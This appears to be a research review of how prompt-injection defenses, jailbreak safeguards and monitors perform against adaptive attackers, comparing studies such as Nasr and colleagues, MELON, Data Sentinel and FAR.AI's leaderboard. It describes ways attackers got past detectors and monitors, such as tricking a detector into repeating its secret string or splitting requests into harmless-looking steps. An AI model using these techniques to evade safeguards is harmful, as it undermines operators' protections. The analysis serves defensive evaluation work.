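| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so a developer who tested any of these defenses on that model with that template would have reported a perfect score. The 1% for Spotlighting has a similar explanation. The model used in that test had already been trained by its developers to resist injections, and the template worked on it only 5% of the time without Spotlighting.

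The adaptive columns also show that some defenses reduce attack success. PIGuard cut the search's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro by 29 points, but the agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Spotlighting cut the rate on GPT-5 Mini by 28 points without a similar drop in completed tasks. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

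### What the contest adds

The search and the contestants had 29 scenarios in common. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the contestants together succeeded in 100%. This comparison favors the contestants, because a success by any one of them counts for the whole group. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

Most challenges in the contest had success rates below 15% per submission, and many were below 5%, but contestants eventually beat every challenge. The results therefore look far less alarming when counted by submission than by task, and the difference is large enough to reverse the conclusion about a defense.

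For several models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the rate was 44% with the defense and 29% without it. Spotlighting probably didn't help the attackers. Contestants chose which challenges to enter and how often to submit, so a skilled group on one challenge, or a few people resubmitting failed attempts on another, could produce a gap of this size. An evaluator who reports only the share of successful submissions is therefore partly measuring who entered and how often they submitted.

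### Defenses that the study left out

Nasr and colleagues did not attack CaMeL or similar defenses, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted material. An injected instruction can't change a plan that is already fixed, so these defenses would, by design, have stopped the attacks in most of the paper's scenarios. Because the defender has already removed that option, the attacker gains little by moving last.

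However, such an agent can only do tasks it can plan in advance. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing these defenses on tasks where the right plan depends partly on the data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* groups CaMeL with FIDES, Progent, RTBAS and FORGE, which all enforce a fixed policy on the agent's actions from outside the model. Developers of several of these systems report almost no successful attacks on AgentDojo. Most of these figures come from static tests, but the external policy is a reason to expect them to hold up better than the figures for filters. The attack success rates above 90% therefore apply to defenses that leave the final decision to a model, and are weak evidence about defenses that don't.

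### Order, knowledge and effort

A rise from 2% to 96% between the static and adaptive attacks combines at least three effects: the adaptive attacker moves last, knows more and makes many more attempts. The static AgentDojo template is a fixed text that takes no account of the defense. The adaptive search used the agent's replies and, against filters, the filter's verdict and confidence score, and it could make hundreds of attempts. The reinforcement-learning attacker was also given the section of each paper that explains how the defense works. The study has no condition that changes only the order of moves.

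Even on undefended models, where there was no defense to respond to, the search raised the success rate from 30% to 100% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0% to 75% on GPT-5 Mini. Much of the gap therefore exists because the template is a weak attack on the model itself. In the table of filters with the missing attack A3, a low score likewise came from the choice of attacks and not from the order of moves.

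The contestants won every challenge without knowing which defense they faced, or whether there was one, so they evidently didn't need to read the defense's design. They could watch the agent work, though. A real attacker who can't do that would have to rehearse on a copy of the system first, which is easy for a product anyone can sign up for and harder for a company's internal agent.

### A benchmark that varies what the attacker sees

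*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) comes closer to separating these causes. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which one language model does a job and another tries to make it break a rule. In one, a coding assistant has a previous user's password in its context and must not reveal it. In another, an assistant decides whether a conference should accept a paper, and the attacker writes the authors' reply to the reviewers. Software checks whether each answer breaks a written rule, for example by containing the password.

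Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 battles of up to 15 rounds. The attacker had access to every earlier attempt, the reply to it and the scorer's feedback. The defender started each round without that history, as if the attacker had opened a new chat.

In the first round, the attackers succeeded in 0% of battles against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. By the fifteenth round, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. If the tolerated rate were 5%, all three models would pass after one round and fail after fifteen. Jain and colleagues gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0% in their ICML 2026 abstract. The lower figures above come from a later version, in which they seem to have rescored the same battles under stricter rules.

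This comparison doesn't separate the effect of observation from the effect of extra attempts, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios. Both groups of attackers had up to 15 attempts, but only one group could see its earlier attempts and the replies. That group won 13 of 36 battles, and the other won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but excluding them still leaves a clear difference of 11 to 0.

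The sample is small, and a true rate of up to about 10% could have produced 0 wins in 36. A model that can't see its past attempts may also keep trying variations on the same idea, so a blind attacker with 15 deliberately different attacks might do better. The main experiment also suggests that seeing the replies helps, though. Attackers won 3 of the 945 battles in the first round and another 32 in the next two rounds. If they had learned nothing from the replies, two more rounds should have added about six.

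Observation helps only attackers that can use what they observe. In the control, Opus won 11 of its 18 battles as an attacker with memory, and GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18. In the main experiment, Opus won 17% of its battles as attacker, Gemini 12% and GPT-5.4 5%. An evaluator who used only GPT-5.4 as the attacker would have reported a low attack success rate even though the attacker moved last. Jain and colleagues add that a model's refusals limit it as an attacker, which is one reason they also want human testers.

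Replaying old attacks shows how they perform when the attacker has to move first. Jain and colleagues took the full sequence of inputs from 62 successful battles and replayed each sequence three times against each of three models. The sequences worked 67% of the time against the model they had originally beaten and 12% of the time against the other two. These were all strong attacks, so the drop comes from using attacks fitted to one system against another, as most static attack sets do, rather than from a lack of effort.

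The average combines very different results for different pairs of models. Sequences that had worked on GPT-5.4 also worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those that had worked on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Sequences that had worked on Opus rarely worked on Gemini (3 of 36), so attacks don't simply carry over from stronger models to weaker ones. How much a static test understates the risk depends heavily on which system its attacks came from.

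Jain and colleagues also tested a defense against an attacker who moves last. They added a paragraph telling the defender to distrust late additions that contradict the original material. Across six scenarios, the attacker's success rate fell from 41% to 26%. Forged authority stopped working in two of them, including the one about accepting a paper, where wins fell from 13 of 45 to none. The paragraph had no effect in the leaked-password scenario, where wins stayed at 18 of 45. A plain instruction can evidently survive 15 rounds of adaptation if it addresses the specific weakness the attacker is using. It is unknown whether it would survive the hundreds of queries that Nasr and colleagues allowed.

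In another experiment, the defender could remember the conversation too. With the attacker's instructions unchanged, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31%. Almost all of the fall came from one scenario, in which the defender extracts tasks from meeting notes. There, the attacker's wins fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. In the other two scenarios combined, its wins fell from 18 of 36 to 16 of 36. An attacker who can open new chats can still avoid the defender's memory.

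An open competition on the same 21 scenarios suggests that the code around a model also matters. Every team used gpt-oss-20b and wrote its own software to prompt the model and check its output. About 6% of attacks succeeded against the best defending team and 32% against the worst. Teams with lower attack success rates did not do noticeably worse on ordinary requests, although the organizers measured the two on different tasks.

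### The same pattern in image classifiers

Earlier defenses against adversarial examples had also failed when attackers adapted to them. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered images. The following year, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner circumvented defenses that obscured the gradients attackers use to find adversarial examples, and warned that such defenses give "a false sense of security". In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and others studied adaptive attacks on published defenses. Nasr and colleagues observe that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defenses from top conferences during this period.

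Adversarial training did better. It made classifiers robust when developers computed new attacks on the current classifier throughout training, as in the min-max formula for the adversarial-examples game, but only against the kind of change used in training. Training on a fixed collection of attacks failed as soon as attackers adapted. Nasr and colleagues see the same mistake in Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, whose developers generated attacks during training but did not prepare the model for an attacker who responds to the finished version.

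Automated attacks work less well on text than on images, but many researchers still run a generic attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues consider this practice worse than what image researchers did a decade ago.

Carlini is an author of all four studies, and Tramèr of the last two, so much of this evidence comes from a small group of unusually skilled attackers. One working attack is enough to show that a defense failed, whoever found it, but it's unclear how many other people could have found these attacks. Jain and colleagues' automated attackers, which needed no such expertise, had much lower success rates.

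### Safeguards on deployed models

Academic defenses are often small additions to a model, built by a few people. Companies that sell frontier models can layer several safeguards and spend months attacking them, and some of their systems have done much better in tests.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) evaluates classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content. People spent thousands of hours attacking the first prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computation. An updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, but its robustness was measured with synthetic tests rather than human attackers.

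Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closed much of this gap. Their system refuses 0.05% of real traffic and needs a fortieth of the computation of their earlier baseline. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. This is a strong result against attackers who moved last, but Anthropic tested its own product, and a method that worked on seven of the eight questions would not count as a success. An operator worried about a single dangerous answer would need a different measurement.

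A month later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against what it called "the best defended systems". The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's human testers also got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. At the end of 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* had stated that every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way, though finding a bypass took much longer than before.

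The clearest recent comparison between companies is FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, broke known jailbreaks into components and built software that recombines them. In July 2026 it reported results from several hundred thousand prompts sent to four models, covering chemical, biological, cyber and related threats. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one.

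None of FAR.AI's attacks broke Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that any universal jailbreak of them would cost more than $14,000. The other two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, each cost less than $300 to break. For Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every domain cost $58, and an attack for cyber alone cost $24.

This test is only partly adaptive by Nasr and colleagues' standard. The software selects the combinations that work on each model, but it always draws on the same components, and nobody redesigned them after studying a particular safeguard. FAR.AI says that expert attackers can do more, and that on some models they found ten times as many universal jailbreaks. It therefore describes the leaderboard as a lower bound on what attackers can do. The low prices are solid evidence that two safeguards fail, because a better attacker could only make them cheaper to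 break. The two good results are weaker evidence because, as with a good score on a static attack set, a better attacker might still succeed.

Deployed systems can show the same difference between generic and tailored attacks. Alibaba's cloud platform offers a language model that grades other models' answers. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, standard attacks had little effect on this model, but optimized inputs with long suffixes substantially raised the scores it gave.

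### Casual attackers

Most people who try to misuse a chatbot won't run a reinforcement-learning attack or spend 1,700 hours on it, and many will give up if a prompt they found online fails. For a company mainly worried about these users, a worst-case rate of 95% may seem irrelevant, and a filter that stops copied prompts may be worth having.

Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are a "useful—but limited" component of a broader defense, because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. They object to presenting such a filter as robust. In most of machine learning, a system that handles familiar cases well has some value even if it struggles with new ones, but an attacker deliberately looks for the new ones. They also reject the argument that a defense is secure merely because breaking it takes computation. If a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break it in a day, that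 is far less computation than breaking a modern cipher would take.

Their own figures suggest that the case for filters is weaker than they claim, at least for prompt injection. AgentDojo's fixed template is a reasonable approximation of a casual attack, and it worked on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro 30% of the time. PromptGuard reduced that to 26% and Model Armor to 28%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the undefended rate was 35%, which PromptGuard left unchanged and Model Armor reduced to 33%. Only PIGuard stopped nearly all of these attacks on both models, but it also stopped the agent from completing almost half of its ordinary tasks. These results come from a single template, and a filter might do better against cruder attacks, but a company can't assume that a filter stops casual misuse without testing that too.

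Casual attackers can also reuse attacks that others have found. Some of the components that worked in FAR.AI's tests came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes. Once a skilled attacker has adapted an attack to a safeguard and posted it, anyone can use it until the company changes the safeguard. A user refused by one model can also try another, so FAR.AI argues that the public's protection depends on the capable model with the weakest safeguards that people can access.

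## Does keeping the defense secret restore the margin?

Attackers can tailor an attack to a safeguard only if they can find out how it behaves, so a company may hope to recover its safety margin by keeping the design secret. In theory, secrecy can help a lot. In the invented table of two filters, hiding a random draw cut the attack success rate from 80% to 46.1%. In practice, an attacker who hasn't read about a defense can often still query it, and each reply reveals something about how it works.

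### Two defenses that rely on a secret

Of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked, MELON and Data Sentinel are the two that rely on a hidden check.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that a hijacked agent's next action no longer depends much on the user's request. MELON therefore runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, such as summarizing the retrieved material. If the agent makes a similar tool call in both runs, such as a payment to the same account, the call probably came from the retrieved material, and MELON stops the agent. MELON also stores calls from earlier steps of the second run, because in the normal run the agent may do some of the user's work before it turns to the injected task.

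MELON reduced the average success rate of four fixed attack templates on AgentDojo from 16% to 0.24% for GPT-4o and from 28.5% to 1.27% for Llama 3.3 70B. Zhu and colleagues assumed an attacker who can edit what the agent retrieves but can't see the model's inputs or outputs.

Data Sentinel uses a second language model as a detector. It instructs the detector to repeat a secret string of seven random characters and ignore the text that follows, then gives it the untrusted text. An injected instruction in that text is likely to keep the detector from repeating the string, so Data Sentinel flags the text if the string is missing from the answer. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) made the detector unusually vulnerable to injected instructions through adversarial training with injections optimized to get past the current detector.

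Liu and colleagues followed Kerckhoffs's principle closely, assuming that the attacker knows the parameters of both models and the wording of the detector's instruction, and lacks only the secret string. Data Sentinel missed at most 6% of their own adaptive attacks, except when the injected task was of the same type as the user's task. In that case, it missed 87% of the optimized attacks.

### MELON with and without a description

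Nasr and colleagues first ran their search against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B with no information about the defense. It succeeded 76% of the time because it happened to find texts that triggered the malicious tool call only in the normal run. They then gave the search full details of the MELON paper and code. It quickly found texts that made the agent behave differently when summarizing, and its success rate rose to 95%. Contestants in the human competition also produced 69 successful injections against MELON.

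If an operator tolerated a 5% rate (an invented figure), the safety margin would be −71 points when the attacker lacks the description of the defense and −90 points when the attacker has it. Keeping the description secret recovers 19 points, but the rate is still far over the limit.

Those 19 points measure how much a written description of the defense helps an attacker who already gets feedback from many attempts. Both versions of the attacker moved last, and the uninformed one learned a good deal from the scores on its earlier attempts. The result is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who plants text in a web page and never finds out what the agent did with it. To measure how much secrecy helps against that attacker, an evaluator would need to test one who gets no feedback.

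The uninformed attacker already succeeded 76% of the time, so the description could add at most 24 percentage points, and it added 19. The same knowledge could add far more against a defense that an uninformed attacker rarely beats. It could also add less than 19 points here if the uninformed attacker had more attempts, since it might have found the same trick on its own.

MELON's neutral request isn't much of a secret, because Zhu and colleagues give an example of it in their paper, but an operator could change it. Zhu and colleagues tried four other requests, including translation and grammar checking, and the success rate of a fixed attack stayed between 0.95% and 1.43%. An attack written for a summary request might fail against a translation request, but an attacker could look for wording that covers any neutral request, which neither team tested.

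Zhu and colleagues also propose running many neutral requests and averaging the results. They show that the chance of missing an attack is then at most

exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

where n is the number of requests, μ is the expected similarity between the two runs when the agent is under attack, and θ is the level at which MELON raises an alarm. With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and 100 requests, the limit is about 0.03%. This holds only while μ is above θ, and an attacker who knows the defense will write texts that make the two runs differ, which lowers μ. If μ fell to 0.3, adding more requests would make MELON miss the attack more consistently. The guarantee is about attacks that people wrote without MELON in mind.

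Some attacks get past MELON without exploiting the hidden request. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that had evaded it in their own tests. In 73% of them, the agent caused the harm through its written reply, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. MELON compares only tool calls, so it would miss these attacks even if the hidden request stayed secret.

### Getting past Data Sentinel without the key

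Data Sentinel's secret is better than MELON's because it is a random string that is easy to replace. There are about 8 billion strings of seven letters, so an attacker has almost no chance of guessing the right one. But *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can instruct the detector to repeat the string without knowing it. This works because the detector reads the string and the attacker's text in the same prompt, and its training has made it follow instructions in that text. The same text gives the agent's main model a different task. In tests with 500 random strings, the attack worked on the detector 94% of the time on average.

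Choudhary and colleagues split the detector's miss rate into two parts:

miss rate = ε₁ + ε₂

The first part, ε₁, is the chance that the detector ignores the injected instruction and repeats the string as its operator intended. The second, ε₂, is the chance that it follows an injected instruction to repeat the string. Making the detector easier to distract lowers ε₁ but raises ε₂. An attacker who moves first with an ordinary injection benefits only from ε₁, so the training looks like a clear improvement until someone designs an attack that exploits ε₂.

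Data Sentinel caught between 1% and 13% of the attacks for six of the seven injected tasks tested, and 53.5% for the seventh, summarization, which was also the task in its training data. The main model then carried out the injected task in up to 88% of cases. Compared with the model it was trained from, Data Sentinel did up to 88% worse on these attacks and about 1% better on older ones.

Liu and colleagues had tried an attack based on much the same idea, and Data Sentinel caught every instance. Choudhary and colleagues used different wording and left out the harmless text that normally surrounds an injection.

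Nasr and colleagues found another way past Data Sentinel. Their reinforcement-learning attacker tried to make the model judge a text's sentiment when the user had asked whether it was spam, and vice versa. It learned to redefine the user's task so that the injected one seemed to be part of it. The model did the wrong task with over 80% accuracy both ways, about as well as without a defense, and the detector missed the attack every time.

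Neither attack required knowing the string in advance. A small, replaceable key satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, but it helps only if the attacker can't get the system to use the key for them.

### An attacker who knows how the defense was trained

The MELON comparison doesn't show whether an uninformed attacker could make up for missing knowledge with more effort. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Alignment Under Pressure* on StruQ and SecAlign, two defenses that train a model to ignore instructions in its data. They ran the GCG search for the same number of steps with and without inside information.

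Both attackers had all the parameters of the finished model. The informed attacker also had checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during the defensive training. It started with the undefended model, where GCG soon finds a suffix that works. It then adjusted this suffix until it worked on the next checkpoint, and repeated this for each checkpoint up to the finished model. Consecutive checkpoints differ only slightly, so a suffix that has stopped working usually needs only a small adjustment. Against SecAlign on Llama 3 8B, the attacker used 102 checkpoints and an average of about 5,000 search steps.

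| Attack success rate | Without checkpoints, 500 steps | Without checkpoints, as many steps as the informed attacker | With checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ on Llama 3 8B | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| StruQ on Mistral 7B | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| SecAlign on Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| SecAlign on Mistral 7B | 30% | 30% | 100% |

The extra steps didn't help the uninformed attacker at all, so the improvement in the last column comes from the checkpoints. Each figure is based on only ten prompts, but a difference between 0 and 9 successes out of ten is too large to be luck. The comparison is a little unfair to the uninformed attacker, because GCG tends to get stuck and the extra steps continued a single search, when many fresh starts might have done better. But Yang and colleagues also tried two other published ways of choosing a starting point against SecAlign on Llama 3 8B, and both succeeded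 0% of the time.

They also tested a model trained to refuse harmful requests. With a suffix of just three tokens, the attack succeeded 20% of the time without checkpoints and 60% with them.

In this study, even the uninformed attacker could see the whole finished defense. A test can therefore report 0% even when the attacker moves last with full access to the model, because the search fails to find an attack that exists. Yang and colleagues conclude that the published rates are low because the search is difficult, and that a better algorithm or a lucky starting point could lead to the same suffixes without any checkpoints. If they are right, keeping checkpoints private only delays these attacks.

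StruQ and SecAlign released their training code and data, so Yang and colleagues could repeat the training to make the checkpoints. They attacked the model this training produced, so the checkpoints matched it exactly. Someone imitating another company's training would have a poorer match, and these figures don't show how much that would matter.

Keeping the checkpoints private also stops helping once someone publishes an attack. Yang and colleagues used the checkpoints to build a single suffix from ten prompts, and it worked unchanged on 79 of 198 other prompts.

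### Three kinds of secret

How long a secret lasts depends on what it is. A replaceable key is a value, such as a password or the key behind a watermark, that the operator can change without redesigning anything. It can stay secret for years if it's long enough and the system's outputs don't reveal it. If it leaks, the damage lasts until the operator issues a new one. But changing the key doesn't stop an attack that works for every key, such as the one on Data Sentinel.

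A fixed design that queries can reveal, such as a filter's rules or MELON's second run, stays secret only until someone has sent enough queries. Suppose, for illustration, that each query has a 1% chance of revealing what the attacker needs. The attacker has an even chance of success after 69 queries and a 99% chance after 459. The search that Nasr and colleagues used could send up to 800. Sending that many to a public product could take hours or days. If attackers can't send queries, the design may stay secret until an employee or a publication reveals it.

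If a defense makes a new random draw for each request, the draw only has to stay secret until that request is over. An attacker can't use earlier draws to predict the next one, however many queries they send. But random draws only help if the options fail against different attacks, as the two filters did. Drawing one of 8 billion strings for Data Sentinel doesn't help against an attack that works for nearly all of them.

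The same secret can be a key if it stays fixed or a fresh draw if it changes with every check. Liu and colleagues used one string as the default throughout their experiments, while Choudhary and colleagues assume a new string for every check. An operator could also turn MELON's neutral request into a fresh draw by picking it at random each time.

### When secrecy belongs in the threat model

Many security researchers consider hiding information a legitimate defense. In *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017) argue that attackers usually start with an advantage, because they can study a network before attacking it, while its defenders know little about the threats they face. Deception can reduce that advantage, as in moving target defense, where the defender keeps changing the system so that the attacker's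 knowledge goes out of date. Pawlick and colleagues note that security models often assume the attacker will observe the defense and react. If the attacker can't, a test based on that assumption will overstate the risk. For example, someone who emails an injection to a company's internal agent may get one attempt and no reply. The company could reasonably decide that a test with hundreds of scored attempts is designed for a more dangerous attacker than the one it faces.

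Nasr and colleagues take the opposite view and recommend that companies give human testers the details of every defense in the system. A company can't be sure what its attackers will find out, and secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues call the security of the layered safeguards on frontier models unclear and report that few researchers had evaluated or attacked them.

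The two views conflict less once evaluators specify which secret they mean in the threat model. Even under Kerckhoffs's principle, the attacker doesn't get the key or the current draw, so an evaluator can withhold those and reveal everything else. Keeping the design secret is harder to justify, since it protects only against attackers who can't query the system or a copy of it, and only while that remains true. It delays other attackers, which is useful if the company has a better defense ready by the time the secret is out. The measured safety of protocols for overseeing an untrusted model also depends on what evaluators assume the model knows.

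An evaluator who doesn't know how long a design will stay secret can test both an informed and an uninformed attacker, as Nasr and colleagues did with MELON. If the uninformed attacker succeeds more often than the company tolerates, the defense fails even if the design stays secret. If only the informed attacker does, the margin depends entirely on secrecy, and the company needs a reason to think the design will stay secret.

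## What changes if the defender can respond to the attack?

Secrecy delays attackers, and a company can use the delay to change its safeguard. In the tests described so far, the developers kept their defense fixed while attackers worked on it. Many companies instead watch for attacks and update their safeguards, so each side keeps responding to the other. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order of moves then depends on how often each side updates.

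### Update speed and the order of moves

Zrnic and colleagues call a decision-maker proactive if it updates more slowly than the people it judges, and reactive if it updates faster. In their example, a spam filter that stays in place for months gives spammers time to find emails that get past it, so the filter's operator is the leader and the spammers follow. If the operator instead retrains the filter every couple of hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, an email that beats today's filter is of little use. A rational spammer then writes the email that will do best after the filter has reacted, which makes the spammer the leader.

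If one side updates fast enough relative to the other, average losses provably approach those of the Stackelberg game in which the slower side leads. The proof allows the faster side unlimited updates between two updates by the slower side, so it can get arbitrarily close to its best response. It also assumes that each side has only one best response, and that the attackers learn well enough to do as well on average as any single fixed choice would have done. When the defender leads, its loss after the attackers respond must be convex, so that gradual improvement can't get stuck at a poor solution. When the attackers lead, their updates must change smoothly with past events.

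Jailbreaks don't fit these assumptions well, since a small change to a filter can lead attackers to use a completely different kind of prompt. The time a real defender takes to update also affects how often attacks succeed. In the invented table of two filters, the wrong filter let through 80% or 90% of attacks and the right one 5% or 10%. Suppose attackers alternate between the two attacks, and the company needs a day to notice each change and switch filters. On average, attacks then succeed 85% of the time on the first day after each change and 7.5% of the time from then until the next change.

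| Attackers change their attack every (invented) | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 10.1% |
| 7 days | 18.6% |
| 1 day | 85% |

These averages assume a steady flow of attacks. If the attackers send all their attacks on the first day after a change, 85% of them succeed, no matter how rarely the attackers change.

Zrnic and colleagues show that if the game isn't zero-sum, both sides can gain when the defender becomes the follower. In one example, people inflate the features that a linear model uses to score them, up to some limit. If the limit is 2 and the features have a true effect of 1, the model's avoidable error is 0.40 when the model leads and 0.25 when the people lead, while the people's gain rises from 0.40 to 0.50. As leaders, people inflate by only half the limit because they know the model will discount whatever they inflate. An attacker who wants exactly the harm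 the company wants to prevent has no such reason to hold back.

### Choosing a reply and choosing the rule for replies

The company fixes a chatbot's parameters before the attacker writes the prompt, and those parameters determine how the chatbot answers. The attacker therefore moves last against the rule that produces the replies, even though the chatbot always answers after it receives the prompt.

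*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the conversation as a game in which the attacker picks a prompt and the defender sees it before picking a response. A response counts as safe if the defender's reward is at least zero. The paper assumes that every prompt has some safe fallback, such as a refusal, and proves that all of the defender's responses are safe in a subgame perfect equilibrium, where the defender gives a best response to every possible prompt. A response with a negative reward would be worse than the fallback, so a defender who always chooses the best available response never gives it.

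The theorem therefore assumes that the defender can find the best response to every prompt, including prompts nobody has thought of. A rule with that ability would lose nothing by committing first. If L(a, r) is the harm when the defender gives reply r to prompt a, and a rule π assigns a reply to every prompt, then

min_π max_a L(a, π(a)) = max_a min_r L(a, r)

On the left side of the equation, the defender commits to a rule and the attacker then picks a prompt. On the right, the defender picks a reply after seeing the prompt. The two sides are equal because an unrestricted rule can assign the best reply to each prompt separately. A real model can't do this, because training it on one prompt also changes its replies to others, and it has to generalize to prompts unlike those it trained on. When the set of rules is restricted, the left side can be higher than the right, and attackers exploit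 the difference.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that finding an exact equilibrium is infeasible for a language model. They approximate one by alternating between training an attacking model to rewrite harmful requests and training the defender to resist that attacker. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this lowered the attack success rate on the fixed set of adversarial prompts in WildGuardTest from 36.5% to 2.3%.

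The finished model did much worse against attackers who could search for weaknesses in it. On HarmBench, unmodified harmful requests succeeded 13.4% of the time, while AutoDAN-turbo, an automated attack, succeeded 54.7% of the time, down from 75% against the original model. In multi-turn conversations, at least one of ten attack strategies worked on 85.4% of requests, down from 94.9% before the training.

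A separate monitor can also respond during a conversation by stopping it. One standard method, CUSUM, keeps a running total of how suspicious each turn looks and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Under certain statistical assumptions, it has the lowest worst-case detection delay for a given rate of false alarms. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested such a monitor on 6,000 conversations, of which 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor raised an alarm in only 12.1% of the successful jailbreaks and in 15.1% of the clean conversations. It read every turn before deciding, but its scoring rule was fixed, and the attackers had split their requests into polite, harmless-looking steps whose scores showed almost no sign of the attack.

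### Image defenses that adapt at test time

Researchers who study image classifiers have tried to give the defender a stronger last move by running extra computation on each image after the attacker submits it. Some defenses alter the image to remove whatever the attacker added, and others adjust the classifier itself.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) retested nine of these defenses on CIFAR-10. The attacker knew the adaptation procedure and all the models involved, but not the random numbers that some defenses drew. For five of the nine defenses, the table shows the share of attacked images that the classifier labels correctly, so higher numbers are better for the defender.

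| What the defense does to each image | Accuracy its developers reported | Accuracy when retested | Same classifier without the defense | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0% | 176 times |
| Alters it until two edited copies get similar outputs | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0% | 518 times |
| Raises the classifier's confidence in its first guess | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
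| Makes it look less suspicious to a tampering detector | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times |
| Restores visual structure, using other images for comparison | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |

All nine defenses did worse than their developers had reported. Four made a robust classifier less accurate under attack. The others either improved robustness slightly at most and required a lot of computation, or protected a weak classifier without making it competitive with classifiers trained by ordinary adversarial training.

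One defense makes the classifier more confident in its first guess. This doesn't change the guess, so an image that fools the classifier still fools it. The defense disrupts only attacks that use the confidence score to search for such images. When Croce and colleagues tried an attack that uses only the final label, the defense made no difference.

Many of the original tests computed attacks on the classifier alone and then replayed them against the full defense, so the attacker did not account for the adaptation. A software default weakened some of these tests further. When AutoAttack fails to fool a classifier, it returns the original image, so developers who replayed its output were partly testing their defenses on unaltered images. One defense, which adds a layer based on differential equations, had an accuracy of 60.9% on AutoAttack's replayed output and 52.2% on images that the attack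 had changed as much as it could. The classifier without the extra layer scored 53.9%.

Other defenses go further and retrain the classifier on the images it has just received. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes the hope that an attacker can't fit an attack to a classifier that doesn't exist yet. But an attacker who knows the retraining procedure can run it in advance. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021), the attacker makes a set of altered images, retrains a copy of the classifier on them, and looks for new alterations that fool all the copies made so far. After several rounds, the images usually fool the defender's retrained classifier too.

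A defense called RMC, which adjusts the model for each new image, labeled 94.2% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly when the attacker did not account for the adjustment, but only 8.0% when the attacker did. An adversarially trained model scored 39.6% with RMC and 44.3% without it. Another defense, DENT, had gained more than 20 percentage points over adversarial training in its developers' tests, but it gained less than 3 points under the new attacks. These tests presented images in their natural order. An attacker who could save up images and choose their order broke DENT completely.

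One form of retraining kept a clear advantage. After the attack arrived, Chen and colleagues drew new random numbers and used them to retrain the model adversarially from scratch. The attacker had prepared against ten models trained in the same way, but the images transferred poorly to the new one. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.1%, compared with 45.3% for a fixed adversarially trained model. The attacker knew the procedure but not the result, as with the secret draw between two filters. A better attack could still lower the 54.1%, and training a new model for every batch of images takes a lot of computation.

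### Patching between attacks

Developers of language models usually collect successful attacks and update their safeguards later, rather than while a user waits. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (November 2024) tested how much a defender could learn from a single example of each attack. They showed the defender one successful prompt from each of six jailbreak strategies and had a language model write about 1,000 similar prompts per strategy. They then trained an input filter on these prompts and ordinary user requests.

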